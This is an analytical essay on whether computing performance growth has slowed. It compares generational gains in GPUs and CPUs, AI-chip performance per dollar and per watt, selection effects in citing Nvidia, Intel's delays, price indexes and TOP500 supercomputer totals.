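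Nvidia may also be giving data-centre products priority over gaming cards, according to a leaker's claim reported by Ahmed (2026) in *Nvidia's next-gen RTX 60 GPUs might not be released until 2028*. GamesRadar+'s *Nvidia GeForce RTX 60-series graphics cards could be sidelined until 2028* noted that a 2028 release would mean the longest gap between generations in 20 years. If the next top card arrives three years after the 5090, even a gain as large as the 4090's would mean a doubling time of almost four years.

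### AMD's Radeon cards

AMD's gaming cards haven't doubled in performance each generation either. In TechSpot's 2022 tests, the RTX 4090 was 71% faster than AMD's RX 6950 XT at 4K. KitGuru's later results imply that the RTX 4090 was 27% faster than the next Radeon, the RX 7900 XTX. Together, these figures put the 7900 XTX roughly 35% ahead of the 6950 XT. This is an estimate because the tests used different games, and it leaves out what AMD had already gained by refreshing the older generation.

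AMD then left the top of the market, with no successor to the 7900 XTX in its 2025 generation. TechPowerUp expected the 5090 to be at least twice as fast as AMD's best new card, compared with a 75% lead over the 7900 XTX. AMD remained competitive at lower prices. TechSpot found AMD's $550 RX 9070 13% faster than the RTX 5070 at 1440p. AMD had chosen a different group of buyers, so comparing only each maker's fastest card would make it look as if AMD had gone backwards.

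### Desktop and laptop processors

**Intel.** Intel's main desktop release of 2026, the Core Ultra 7 270K Plus, is a refresh of its 2024 design. In the multi-core test of Cinebench 2026, TechSpot found it 10% faster than the Core i9-14900K, Intel's top chip of October 2023. At that rate, performance would double in about 18 years. The 270K Plus was 23% faster than the chip it replaced, the 265K, in the same test, but it has 24 cores compared with 20.

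The FPS Review's *Intel Core Ultra 7 270K Plus vs Intel Core Ultra 9 285K* (2026) compared the 270K Plus with the 285K, the top chip of the 2024 generation, which also has 24 cores. The 270K Plus was 5% faster in Cinebench but only about 1% faster on average in multi-core programs. Single-core speed has hardly changed. Tom's Hardware's *Intel Core Ultra 7 270K Plus review* found the chip 2% faster than the 265K at decoding an image on one core. Price improved more than speed, since the 270K Plus costs about $300 and the older 14900K launched at $589.

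Intel's laptop chips for 2026, code-named Panther Lake, use a new design and a new manufacturing process. Intel claimed that they were over 50% faster in multi-core work than Lunar Lake, its 2024 chip for thin laptops, at similar power. But Panther Lake has up to 16 cores, compared with Lunar Lake's eight. Against Arrow Lake-H, an earlier laptop chip that also has up to 16 cores, Intel claimed similar multi-core speed for 30% less power. The single-core gain was about 10% over both chips. At that rate, single-core speed would take nearly ten years to double.

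AMD's top mainstream desktop chips have had 16 cores for three generations, which makes them easier to compare. AMD reported a single-core gain of up to 29% from the Ryzen 9 5950X of 2020 to the 7950X of 2022, and multi-core Cinebench scores rose by about 45%. The 7950X used a newer manufacturing process and had a much higher power limit, 230 W instead of 142 W. For the 9950X of August 2024, AMD claimed 16% more work per clock cycle at the same top clock speed, and multi-core Cinebench scores rose by only about 10%. The single-core gains imply a doubling time of about five years for the 7950X and almost nine years for the 9950X.

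AMD's latest desktop and laptop processors in 2026 still use the 9950X's generation of cores. Intel and AMD are now almost level in performance. Tech4Gamers' *Intel Core Ultra 7 270K Plus Review* found Intel's 2026 chip 5% ahead of the 9950X on all cores and 3% behind on a single core in Geekbench 6. Slow growth at both firms is stronger evidence of a common limit than slow growth at Intel alone would be, because Intel might have fallen behind.

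Qualcomm's laptop processors have improved much faster. The company says that the Snapdragon X2 Elite Extreme, announced in September 2025 for laptops due in 2026, is up to 39% faster on one core and 50% faster on all cores than the first Snapdragon X Elite, announced 23 months earlier. At those rates, performance doubles every 4.0 years on one core and every 3.3 years on all cores. The multi-core gain was no larger than the 50% increase in the number of cores, from 12 to 18. The single-core gain is more impressive, but it is Qualcomm's own figure and covers only the second generation of a new product line.

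### Longer waits between designs

The reports so far suggest that generations are getting longer for desktop computers, contrary to Premise 2. The table counts new designs but not refreshes.

| Product line | Last gap between new designs | Expected next gap |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GeForce | 28 months | about 36 months or more |
| AMD Ryzen desktop | 23 months | at least 33 months |
| Intel Core desktop | 24 months | 28 months |

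Haslam (2026), in *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed*, expects Intel's next desktop chips, code-named Nova Lake, in February 2027. Schilling, in *Zen 6 mit TSMC N2X*, reported that AMD's next desktop processors would probably arrive only after the Computex trade fair in mid-2027. Le Gohlisse (2026), in *AMD Zen 6*, traced this claim to a forum post and added that laptop versions might appear in January.

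These dates are rumours or expectations, and the new designs could bring larger gains. The leaked Nova Lake chips have up to 28 cores, and TechSpot's *Intel's leaked 28-core Nova Lake CPU beats the Core Ultra 9 285K* reported a single-core lead over Intel's 2024 flagship. The leaked chips have a top clock speed of 5.5 GHz, slightly below the flagship's 5.7 GHz, so any single-core lead would have to come from doing more work per cycle.

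### Consumer products ranked by doubling time

All these tests measure throughput with many cores working at once, using games for the graphics cards and multi-core benchmarks for the processors. The Qualcomm gain is the company's own figure, and the Radeon and Ryzen gains are approximate. Apple's multi-core doubling time since the M1, 4.3 years, would fall near the middle.

| Step | Gain | Months between launches | Doubling time (years) |
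|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 3090 to 4090 | 73% | 25 | 2.6 |
| Qualcomm X Elite to X2 Elite Extreme | 50% | 23 | 3.3 |
| AMD Ryzen 5950X to 7950X | 45% | 23 | 3.5 |
| AMD Radeon, 2020 to 2022 generation | 35% | 24 | 4.6 |
| Intel 265K to 270K Plus | 23% | 17 | 4.7 |
| Nvidia RTX 4090 to 5090 | 27% | 28 | 6.7 |
| Nvidia RTX 4070 to 5070 | 20% | 23 | 7.2 |
| AMD Ryzen 7950X to 9950X | 10% | 23 | 14 |
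| Intel 14900K to 270K Plus | 10% | 29 | 18 |

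## Performance per dollar and per watt

The average dollar spent on AI chips at the end of 2025 bought about two and a half times as much peak performance as at the start of 2023, much less of a gain than buyers might expect from the chips' headline speeds. Energy efficiency has improved less evenly. Nvidia's Rubin does more than twice as much 8-bit arithmetic per watt as Blackwell Ultra, but only slightly more 16-bit arithmetic.

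Both ratios matter for premise 3, which says that the gains come from better technology. If a maker replaces a $30,000 chip with one that is twice as fast and costs $60,000, a company with $3 million can buy 50 new chips instead of 100 old ones and gets the same total speed. If all progress were like this, computing would grow only as fast as budgets did. Similarly, if the new chip is twice as fast but uses twice the power, a data centre with a fixed electricity supply gets no more total speed from it. Using 50 chips instead of 100 does require fewer cables and switches and reduces the time spent exchanging data, but these advantages are usually worth much less than a doubling of speed.

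### The average AI chip sold

In a 2026 analysis, Epoch AI estimated the performance per dollar of 24 AI chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon, Huawei and the Chinese maker Cambricon. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the total performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (TPP × units sold) / Σ (price × units sold)

TPP is peak speed times the number of bits, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. Unlike Epoch AI's older trends, this measure gives widely sold chips more weight than rare ones.

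Performance per dollar rose from about 560 billion bit-operations per second to 1.4 trillion. An exponential curve fitted to the 12 quarters grows by 49% a year (90% confidence interval: 36% to 66%), doubling every 1.7 years. Without the inflation adjustment, growth is 45% a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave 49% in November.

The next table, calculated from Epoch AI's quarterly data, shows why growth came in spurts. The last column is scaled so that the H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

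| Quarter | H100 and H200 share of spending | Blackwell share of spending | Performance per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 2023 | 48% | 0% | 0.92 |
| Q4 2023 | 86% | 0% | 0.89 |
| Q2 2024 | 70% | 0% | 0.98 |
| Q4 2024 | 51% | 20% | 1.29 |
| Q2 2025 | 14% | 60% | 1.96 |
| Q4 2025 | 1% | 79% | 2.32 |

Until mid-2024, most spending went to one chip whose price was falling slowly, so performance per dollar grew only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled each year as customers switched to Blackwell.

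Quarterly spending rose even faster, from $3.8 billion to $60 billion. Total performance sold per quarter therefore grew about 40-fold, or 5.3 doublings. Four of those doublings came from higher spending and only 1.3 from more performance per dollar.

### How reliable the 49% is

The period covers only one change of generation, so the growth rate depends heavily on the dates chosen. The H100 line accounted for 48% of spending in the first quarter of 2023, and Blackwell accounted for 47% two years later. Between those two similar points, performance per dollar grew by 32% a year. It grew by 61% a year from the last quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025, when Blackwell dominated sales as the H100 once had. Epoch AI's confidence interval doesn't capture the effect of the choice of dates well, because it comes from resampling the same 12 quarters.

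The number format also affects measured performance, even in TPP. The GB300, the rack version of Blackwell Ultra, has a TPP of 60,000 in FP4 but only 40,000 in FP8 or FP16, because its extra circuits work only in FP4. Epoch AI's numbers are consistent with the higher value. With the lower one, the GB300 offers less performance per dollar than the GB200 it replaced, and growth across the whole market falls from 49% to about 40% a year. The higher rate applies only to customers who can use 4-bit numbers.

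The prices are estimates because most AI chips have no list price. Epoch AI pieced together one typical price for each chip from reported deals, executives' statements and the value of orders. Only the H100's price changes over time, from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Google and Amazon mostly use their chips themselves or rent them out, so Epoch AI used what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes their chips look cheap. Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9 on the scale in the table above, compared with 2.3 for the GB300.

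However, the low prices of Google's and Amazon's chips have little effect on the growth rate. A fit to only the Nvidia chips that Epoch AI lists separately gives growth of 48% a year.

Relying on peak performance is probably a bigger problem, because it can overstate gains in training speed. Blackwell's first MLPerf training results were just over twice as fast as Hopper's, and Epoch AI's figures imply that a GB200 cost about 1.4 times as much as an H100 did in 2025. Training speed per dollar therefore rose about 1.5-fold at first, while total processing performance (TPP) per dollar rose 1.8-fold. Later software increased the gain in training speed.

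### From the P100 to the GB300

Comparing chips several generations apart avoids relying on a single change of generation. According to Epoch AI, the GB300 has roughly 200 times the performance of the P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation, which works out to about 37 times the performance per dollar. Performance therefore doubled about 7.6 times, but performance per dollar doubled only about 5.2 times because the price also doubled about 2.5 times.

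A 37-fold gain over a little more than nine years is 47% a year, close to the recent rate. But a factor of about four came from the one-time introduction of matrix units. Without it, the gain is nine or ten times, or about 27% a year.

Other studies mostly find slower growth than 49%. An earlier Epoch AI study covered 470 GPUs from 2006 to 2021, including gaming cards, and used FP32 speed without matrix units. Del Sozzo and colleagues used launch prices for Nvidia's data-centre GPUs, without adjusting for inflation. They also cite Baily and co-authors, who found that the price of a given amount of GPU speed fell by 24% a year, which means that speed per dollar rose by 32% a year.

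| Study and chips | Measure | Growth per dollar, per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | FP32 | 33% | 2.5 |
| Epoch AI, 26 GPUs used for machine learning | FP32 | 40% | 2.1 |
| Baily and co-authors, GPUs of all classes | FP32 | 32% | 2.5 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, all data-centre GPUs | FP16 | 41% | 2.0 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues, top GPU of each year | FP16 | 37% | 2.2 |
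| Epoch AI, chips sold 2023–2025 | TPP | 49% | 1.7 |

The MIT group's 41% is best compared with Epoch AI's 45% before adjusting for inflation, and the two figures are close. Growth of 41% a year doubles performance per dollar in two years, which is about the time between Nvidia's new designs. So for AI arithmetic, performance per dollar has also come close to doubling each generation. This is some of the best evidence for premise 3, because higher prices can't explain it.

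Memory bandwidth per dollar has improved much more slowly than arithmetic per dollar. In the MIT study, it grew by 5.6% a year on the top chips and 7.8% on all data-centre chips, which means doubling every 9 to 13 years. For work limited by memory, such as generating text for a few users, the gain per dollar was therefore far smaller than the gain in arithmetic.

### Rising prices and power

Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the launch price of Nvidia's top chip rose by 22.7% a year from 2007 to 2025, doubling every 3.4 years. Its rated power rose by 8.6% a year, from 171 W to 1,100 W. Across all the company's data-centre GPUs, price rose by 14.8% a year and power by 4.6%. Power rose slowly across the full range partly because ordinary plug-in cards can draw only about 300 W.

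The effect on performance per dollar or per watt follows from

growth in the ratio = (1 + growth in performance) / (1 + growth in price or power) − 1

For the top chips, FP16 performance grew by 68.7% a year. Their prices rose by 22.7% a year, so performance per dollar grew by the 37% shown in the table. Their power rose by 8.6% a year, so performance per watt grew by 55%. Measured in doublings, higher prices offset about two-fifths of the gain in speed, and higher power offset about one-sixth. General inflation explains a small part of the price rise.

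The price trend is less certain than the power trend. Nvidia doesn't usually announce a retail price for its top chips, and large customers negotiate their own deals. The MIT group had to leave about a third of its GPUs out of its price analysis.

### How much power Rubin uses

Published power ratings for Nvidia's Rubin range from 1,800 to 2,300 W. In early 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* described an analyst's report that Nvidia had raised the rating from the lower figure to the higher one to stay ahead of AMD, so the two looked like an old specification and a new one.

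The 1,800 W and 2,300 W figures are two power settings of the same Rubin GPU, according to *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026). Nvidia considers the lower setting, Max-Q, the most efficient, while the higher one, Max-P, gives the most speed. Operators can also choose any other limit up to 2,300 W. Nvidia's June datasheet supports this explanation, since its projections for one Rubin system still assume 1,800 W per GPU.

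The faster setting is less efficient because a faster clock usually needs a higher voltage, which increases the energy used each time a transistor switches. Chu and colleagues report that Max-P raises a whole rack's power draw by 20% but increases performance by much less.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia shares Blackwell Ultra's secrets* lists power ratings of 1,400 W for Blackwell Ultra and 1,200 W for the original Blackwell. These ratings cover only the GPU package. A data centre must also power other processors, network equipment and cooling. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* allows 5 MW for 1,152 Rubin GPUs, or 4.3 kW each, about twice the chip's own rating.

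### Speed per watt

The table divides peak dense speed by rated power. NVIDIA lists 360 PFLOP/s in FP16 for a GB300 rack, or 5 PFLOP/s per GPU, but the server seller SuperX's specification page, *NVIDIA GB300*, marks that figure as sparse. The dense speed is therefore 2.5 PFLOP/s per GPU, the same as the original Blackwell's.

| Chip | Rated power | FP16 TFLOP/s per watt | FP8 TFLOP/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
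| H100 | 700 W | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| GB200 | 1,200 W | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| GB300 | 1,400 W | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| Rubin, Max-Q | 1,800 W | up to 2.2 | up to 9.7 |
| Rubin, Max-P | 2,300 W | 1.7 | 7.6 |

The Max-Q figures are upper limits because they are based on Rubin's full advertised speed, which it may not reach at 1,800 W. Judging by the rack figures, it could run up to a sixth slower, which would put its FP16 efficiency between 1.85 and 2.2 TFLOP/s per watt, or 4% to 24% better than the GB300's. At 2,300 W, its efficiency is about 3% worse than the GB300's.

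*Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) found that the efficiency of leading AI chips had historically doubled every two years. At that rate, Rubin would have reached about 4.3 TFLOP/s per watt in FP16, roughly twice what it offers. FP16 efficiency has almost stopped improving since the first Blackwell chips. Efficiency in the narrower FP8 format has kept to the old trend, growing 35% to 45% a year since the H100.

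AMD's latest generation did somewhat better at 16-bit precision. The MI455X uses more power than the MI355X but does up to 1.4× as much computation per watt.

Results from real training runs are similar to the FP16 figures. Nvidia's published MLPerf results don't include measured power, so the next table uses the chips' rated power. It assumes that Rubin trained equally fast at its Max-Q and Max-P settings, so the Max-Q column is optimistic if Nvidia ran the tests at Max-P.

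| Rubin compared with GB300 | Speed per GPU | Speed per watt at 1,800 W | Speed per watt at 2,300 W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest gain | 1.4× | 1.09× | 0.85× |
| Average of seven tests | 1.56× | 1.21× | 0.95× |
| Largest gain (DeepSeek-V3) | 1.94× | 1.51× | 1.18× |

On average, most or all of Rubin's gain in training speed over the GB300 came with a matching increase in rated power. Inference improved more, though the tenfold gain per watt that Koparkar reports for AI agents depends on requiring fast responses.

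Nvidia's projected speedups for scientific work are also smaller per watt. In its datasheet, Nvidia expects Rubin to run simulations of fluids and underground rock three to four times as fast as Grace Hopper, a system from the H100's generation. But it assumes 1,800 W per GPU for Rubin and 700 W for the older chip, so the gain per watt is only 1.2× to 1.6×. The projected gain per watt is up to 2.3× for training AI models and up to 3.1× for inference.

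Electricity is a small part of the cost of an AI chip. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a GB300 running at its rated power all year uses about $1,200 of electricity, or 3% of the $42,000 purchase price that Epoch AI's figures imply. The bigger reason efficiency matters is that many operators can't get a larger power supply. Chu and colleagues say that several large cloud companies and AI laboratories limit their GPUs' power both for this reason and to improve efficiency.

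### Manufacturing cost, purchase price and rent

A chip's manufacturing cost, purchase price and rental price can move in different directions. The manufacturing cost comes closest to measuring the technology. The purchase price adds the maker's margin, and the rental price also depends on demand that month.

Nvidia has reported a gross margin, the share of sales left after the direct cost of the products, of more than 70% in recent years. If that margin applies to the GB300, the chip costs Nvidia about $13,000. If it were valued at cost, as Epoch AI values Google's chips, it would score almost 8 on the scale used earlier, above the TPU v6e's 5.9. Google's apparent lead may therefore reflect Nvidia's profit more than better engineering. If competition cut Nvidia's margin from 70% to 50%, the same chip would sell for 40% less, and its performance per dollar would rise without any change in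 the technology.

**Manufacturing costs** have faced upward pressure in 2026 from a memory shortage as well as the rising price of advanced wafers. In February, Chu and colleagues reported that ordinary memory had become much more expensive. The price of the fast memory stacked beside the GPU dies had risen less, because makers sell more of it under long-term contracts.

Rubin racks are exposed to both. By Nvidia's specifications, a full rack has about 21 TB of the fast kind of memory and 54 TB of ordinary memory for its processors, compared with 17 TB of ordinary memory in a GB300 rack. Customers can save money by choosing smaller memory modules, which reduce the ordinary memory by a third. The reported plan to give Rubin Ultra shorter memory stacks suggests that the shortage is also affecting the design of future chips.

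**Purchase prices** will determine whether Rubin continues the trend in performance per dollar, but Epoch AI's series ends before the chip went on sale. Rubin would match the performance per dollar of a $42,000 GB300 at a price of about $98,000 by TPP, $68,000 by FP16 speed, or $66,000 by average training speed. At $80,000, for example, it would be clearly better value than the GB300 by TPP, which is Epoch AI's measure, but worse value for a customer who trains models like those in MLPerf.

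**Rental prices** rose in early 2026, even for old chips. In January, Amazon's cloud division raised its price for reserving servers with H200 GPUs by about 15%. Trade reports that spring put one-year H100 rentals at around $2.35 an hour, up from a low of about $1.70 in October 2025. At those rates, a dollar bought 28% less H100 computing than it had five months earlier.

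## What one firm's gains show about computing as a whole

Premise 4 of the argument from leading firms, that these firms represent computing as a whole, is the hardest to defend. While Nvidia's peak speeds kept doubling, single-core speed on ordinary processors grew by only about 11% a year. The combined speed of the world's listed supercomputers once doubled every 14 months and now takes about two years to double. Sales of AI computing power are growing much faster, but more than half of that growth comes from higher spending.

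### Four meanings of "general slowdown"

Someone who says that computing has slowed may mean any of four things, and one firm's record is more relevant to some of them than to others.

| What may have slowed | How to measure it | Whose record is relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Transistor density | Transistors per square millimetre on the newest process | A manufacturer's, such as TSMC's |
| Speed of general-purpose processors | Scores of ordinary CPUs on ordinary programs | Apple's, AMD's or Intel's, but not that of Nvidia's GPUs |
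| Performance per dollar | Speed divided by price, weighted by sales | That of a firm with most of the sales, if outsiders know its prices |
| Total computing power | Combined speed of all chips sold or in use | No single chip's, because the total depends on how many chips people buy |

Nvidia's record is most relevant to performance per dollar, and only for AI. Its Blackwell chips accounted for 79% of the spending that Epoch AI counted in late 2025, so its record is close to that of the whole AI market. Apple's record is relevant to general-purpose speed, but its processors don't double each generation, so they fail premise 1 regardless of premise 4.

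A doubling by one firm shows that large gains in chip performance are still possible. But progress could be slowing overall, because the average rate of improvement can fall even while one firm improves quickly.

### Firms chosen after the fact

People cite Nvidia because its chips got faster. In 2010, they would more likely have chosen Intel to represent computing. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chip firm has a 30% chance of doubling its performance in some period if there is no general slowdown, and a 10% chance if there is one. If we name a firm in advance and it doubles its performance, the result favours "no slowdown" by 0.3 / 0.1, or 3 to 1.

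Now suppose we look at 20 independent firms and pick the best one afterwards. The relevant chance is that at least one of them doubles, so the ratio becomes

(1 − 0.7²⁰) / (1 − 0.9²⁰) = 0.9992 / 0.8784 ≈ 1.14

The evidence now barely favors continued doubling over a slowdown, by 1.14 to 1, because even in a slowdown there was an 88% chance that at least one firm would have a success to report.

Counting all the firms that double performance avoids the problem. If k of the 20 firms do, the ratio is 3^k × (7/9)^(20 − k), because each of them contributes a factor of 0.3/0.1 and each of the other firms contributes a factor of 0.7/0.9.

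| Firms that double, out of 20 | What the count favours |
|---|---|
| 2 | A slowdown, 10 to 1 |
| 3 | A slowdown, 2.7 to 1 |
| 4 | No slowdown, 1.5 to 1 |
| 6 | No slowdown, 22 to 1 |

Defenders of the argument can reply that Nvidia was singled out years ago. The Chip Letter recounts that Christopher Mims of the Wall Street Journal wrote in 2020 that the chips behind AI "more than double in performance every two years", and called this Huang's law. Joel Hruska of ExtremeTech answered that it was too early to declare a law and proposed waiting until 2030. Nvidia's results since then therefore can't be the reason it was singled out. From the A100 of May 2020 to Rubin, peak FP16 performance doubled about every 18 months, which meets Mims's standard with four years left until Hruska's date.

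Later chips do not match the record that inspired the name "Huang's law". Dally had told Mims that the performance of Nvidia's chips on one class of AI calculation rose 317-fold between November 2012 and May 2020, doubling every 11 months. The Chip Letter suggests a weaker law, in which AI hardware improves faster than Moore's law but at a declining rate, and this fits the later chips better. Mims's prediction was about AI chips, so its success is good evidence that they haven't stalled but little evidence about other processors.

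### A shared manufacturer

Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Qualcomm all rely on TSMC for their most advanced chips, so their successes are not independent. In the example above, if two firms named in advance both doubled performance, and their results were independent, the evidence would favour "no slowdown" by 9 to 1. If the second firm's result always matched the first's, its success would add no evidence and the ratio would stay at 3 to 1. Real cases fall between these ratios. AMD's AI chips are closer to 3 to 1 than most, because AMD uses the same manufacturer as Nvidia and has also followed Nvidia's design choices.

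One reply is that little of Nvidia's progress came from its manufacturer. Dally attributes only about one in eight of Nvidia's doublings to better manufacturing. Apple has had access to the same factories, often earlier, but its single-core speed has grown by only 13% per generation.

This reply is sound but doesn't support premise 4. If the gains come from TSMC's manufacturing, the firms together provide roughly one piece of evidence. If they come from Nvidia's own design choices, other firms may not be able to make similar ones. For example, an ordinary processor can't run a web browser twice as fast by switching to 4-bit numbers.

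### Specialised chips

Nvidia's gains depend heavily on matrix units, and supercomputer tests show that these help some machines much more than others. HPL, the test behind the TOP500 supercomputer list, solves a huge set of linear equations with 64-bit numbers. HPL-MxP, a related test, allows shorter number formats for most of the work. TOP500's *Highlights* (2026) reports that a SoftBank machine built from Nvidia B200s ran 24 times as fast on HPL-MxP as on HPL. LineShine, a Chinese machine with no GPUs, ran only 3.6 times as fast.

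The economics of specialisation further weaken Nvidia's success as evidence about ordinary processors. In *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, Svenja Spanuth and Neil Thompson, who later co-wrote the MIT study of Nvidia's GPUs, argued that slow progress in general-purpose chips encourages buyers to switch to specialised ones. Suppose a specialised chip starts with a tenfold lead and then stops improving. If ordinary processors improve by 52% a year, as they did in the 1990s, they catch up in 5.5 years. At 11% a year they need 22 years, which makes the cost of designing the specialised chip much easier to recover.

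A boom in specialised chips is therefore roughly what we should expect if progress in general-purpose chips has slowed. Thompson and Spanuth add that as buyers switch to specialised chips, makers of general-purpose chips have less money to improve them, so those chips improve even more slowly.

The reply to this objection is that specialised chips keep taking on more kinds of work. TOP500 notes that mixed-precision methods can match the accuracy of 64-bit arithmetic on the HPL-MxP problem. In June 2026, 276 of the 500 systems on its list had accelerators such as GPUs, up from 255 six months earlier. Measured by the arithmetic that chips perform, AI chips may already account for most computing. One could reasonably treat Nvidia as representative of total arithmetic, but not of the speed of spreadsheets, databases or most existing software.

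### Gains from buying more silicon

A firm can also improve its own record by taking a larger share of the world's chip production. Suppose the number of wafers is fixed and a new process gets 1.3 times as much computing performance from each. If one firm raises its share of the wafers from 10% to 20%, its total output rises 2.6-fold. Everyone else's share falls from 90% to 80%, so their combined output grows by only 16%. Output for the whole industry rises only 1.3-fold. If the firm used its extra wafers to make larger chips instead of more chips, its gain would look like faster technological progress.

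Del Sozzo and colleagues contrast the rising power use and prices of GPUs with the best decades of CPU progress. They estimate that Nvidia's B300 uses 2.2 to 3.1 times as much power as the top Intel and AMD processors of 2025 and costs almost five times as much.

But extra silicon can't explain all of the gains, because performance per dollar has also grown by roughly 40–50% a year. Demand from AI companies also funds new factories, so the number of wafers can grow over several years. The objection is therefore strongest over a short period, such as the step from the H100 to the B200.

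### Intel and the "end of Moore's law"

One firm's delays can also be mistaken for a slowdown across the whole industry. For decades Intel had the world's most advanced factories, and many people treated its schedule as the schedule of Moore's law. In July 2015 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that the time between new manufacturing processes had grown from two years to about two and a half. Intel had planned to sell 10 nm processors in 2016 but didn't deliver them in volume until 2019. In 2020 it announced that yields on its next process were about a year behind target.

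Meanwhile, TSMC began mass production of its 7 nm process in 2018 and its 5 nm process in 2020. Its 7 nm process was roughly as dense as Intel's 10 nm, for which Intel had set an unusually ambitious target of 2.7 times the density of its previous process. Intel's delays were therefore partly its own failure rather than a limit on the whole industry.

The best-known chart of processor speed, by John Hennessy and David Patterson, two pioneers of processor design, covers the start of this period. Their textbook *Computer Architecture* (2017 edition) gives the growth rates in the first four rows below, which come from standard tests of ordinary programs. The last three rows add the single-core gains of recent chips.

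| Period or chips | Growth per year | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 1.7 |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 3.3 |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 6.1 |
| From 2015 | 3.5% | 20 |
| Apple M1 to M6, 2020–2026 | 11% | 6.6 |
| AMD 5950X to 9950X, 2020–2024 | about 11% | about 6.6 |
| Qualcomm X Elite to X2 Elite Extreme, 2023–2025 | 19% | 4.0 |

Hennessy and Patterson attributed the 3.5% to the end of Moore's law, but the newest chips in their chart all came from Intel, which was then stuck on its 14 nm process. The later rows suggest that growth recovered to about its 2011–2015 rate, though the comparison is rough because they use different tests and some of the makers' own figures. The slowdown in general-purpose speed since 2003 is very large and well established, but the near standstill after 2015 seems to have been largely specific to Intel.

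In the invented example, picking the worst of 20 firms afterwards is even less informative than picking the best. At least one firm is almost certain to miss a doubling whether or not there is a slowdown, so the ratio is 1 to 1. If we had named Intel in advance, its failure would favour a slowdown by 0.9 / 0.7, or about 1.3 to 1. Intel's actual failure was somewhat stronger evidence, because a market leader should have had more than a 30% chance of keeping up.

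For transistor density, though, the best manufacturer is a better guide to progress across computing than the average one, because customers can change suppliers. AMD moved its main processors to TSMC's 7 nm process in 2019, and Apple began replacing Intel's chips in its computers in 2020. Intel's manufacturing problems slowed the customers who stayed with it. But customers have fewer suppliers to choose from than they used to. Around two dozen companies ran leading-edge factories in the early 2000s, and by 2020 only TSMC, Samsung and Intel did.

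### Intel's list prices

Intel may also have distorted the official statistics on chip prices. In the US Producer Price Index, these prices appeared to have almost stopped falling, which people took as a sign of slow innovation, according to Newswise's *New study suggests that rapid innovation in semiconductors provides hope*. Byrne, Oliner and Sichel (2017) argued in *How Fast are Semiconductor Prices Falling?* that the index was wrong.

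The index used a "matched model", which follows the list price of the same product over time, as *Breaking Moore's Law Does Not Compute* explains. Suppose a $300 processor scores 100 on a speed test, and a year later its maker sells a new one at the same price that scores 150. If the maker cuts the old chip to $200, the index shows a 33% fall. If the maker leaves the old chip at $300, the index shows no change, although $300 now buys 50% more speed. Intel used to cut the prices of old chips when new ones arrived, but it largely stopped during the 2000s.

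Byrne and colleagues replaced the matched-model index with a hedonic index, which estimates how price depends on performance and then tracks the price of a given level of performance. The two methods gave very similar results until 2004 and then diverged. The next table converts the average annual price declines from each method for 2008–2013 into performance per dollar.

| Index | Price change per year | Doubling time of performance per dollar | Gain over five years |
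|---|---|---|---|
| Official index | −8% | 8.3 years | 1.5× |
| Byrne and colleagues | −43% | 1.2 years | 17× |

The official index shows almost no progress, while the other index shows a faster pace than Moore's law. The 43% is surprisingly high, however, because Hennessy and Patterson's figures show the speed of the best processors growing by only 12–23% a year in the same period. Most of the gain in performance per dollar must therefore have come from extra cores or lower prices.

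Kenneth Flamm, another co-author of the MIT study, reached a gloomier conclusion in *Measuring Moore's Law*. While Moore's law was working well, the cost of making a transistor fell by 20–30% a year on average. Flamm found that quality-adjusted prices later fell more slowly for memory chips, for chips that outside manufacturers make to order, and for Intel's processors. To test the Intel case, he built a new index from detailed chip characteristics and used retail prices as well as Intel's list prices. The slowdown he found therefore can't be fully explained by list prices being slow to change.

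The two results conflict less than they seem to, because prices could fall much faster than 8% a year and still fall more slowly than in the late 1990s. Flamm's evidence is better for judging computing as a whole because it includes memory and contract manufacturing. Intel's processors made up a large part of the market, but Flamm examined why their prices might behave differently from other chips' prices.

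Profit margins are one reason chip prices can change at a different pace from technology. Aizcorbe (2002), in *Why Are Semiconductor Prices Falling So Fast?*, found that Intel's markups shrank substantially in the 1990s, so part of the fall in chip prices came from lower profits rather than better technology. A 2006 paper by Aizcorbe, Oliner and Sichel warned against treating price changes as changes in the pace of technology "even over moderately long periods". The same caution applies to Nvidia, given its large margins.

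### The world's supercomputers

The TOP500 list ranks the 500 fastest known supercomputers twice a year by their HPL scores. HPL uses 64-bit arithmetic, so makers can't raise the list's total by switching to shorter number formats. The figures for 2013 and earlier come from older editions of the list, the 2020 total from TOP500 (2020), and the November 2026 total from a Chinese news report, *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一* (翁, 2026). One EFLOP/s is a thousand PFLOP/s.

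| List | Combined speed (EFLOP/s) | Growth per year since the row above | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | 0.000001 | – | – |
| June 2013 | 0.22 | about 84% | 1.1 |
| November 2020 | 2.43 | 38% | 2.2 |
| November 2025 | 14.99 | 44% | 1.9 |
| November 2026 | 19.57 | 31% | 2.6 |

Growth, measured in doublings per year, fell by about half and then stayed near the lower rate. The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm* dates the start of the decline to 2008 and attributes it mainly to the end of Dennard scaling. Some of the slowdown also came from buyers replacing their machines less often.

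The last row covers too short a period to show a further slowdown. LineShine alone accounted for nearly half of the year's increase, and without it the total would have grown by about 16%. TOP500's page *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) reports that the November 2026 list had the same top ten as June's and only 27 new systems, the fewest in the list's history.

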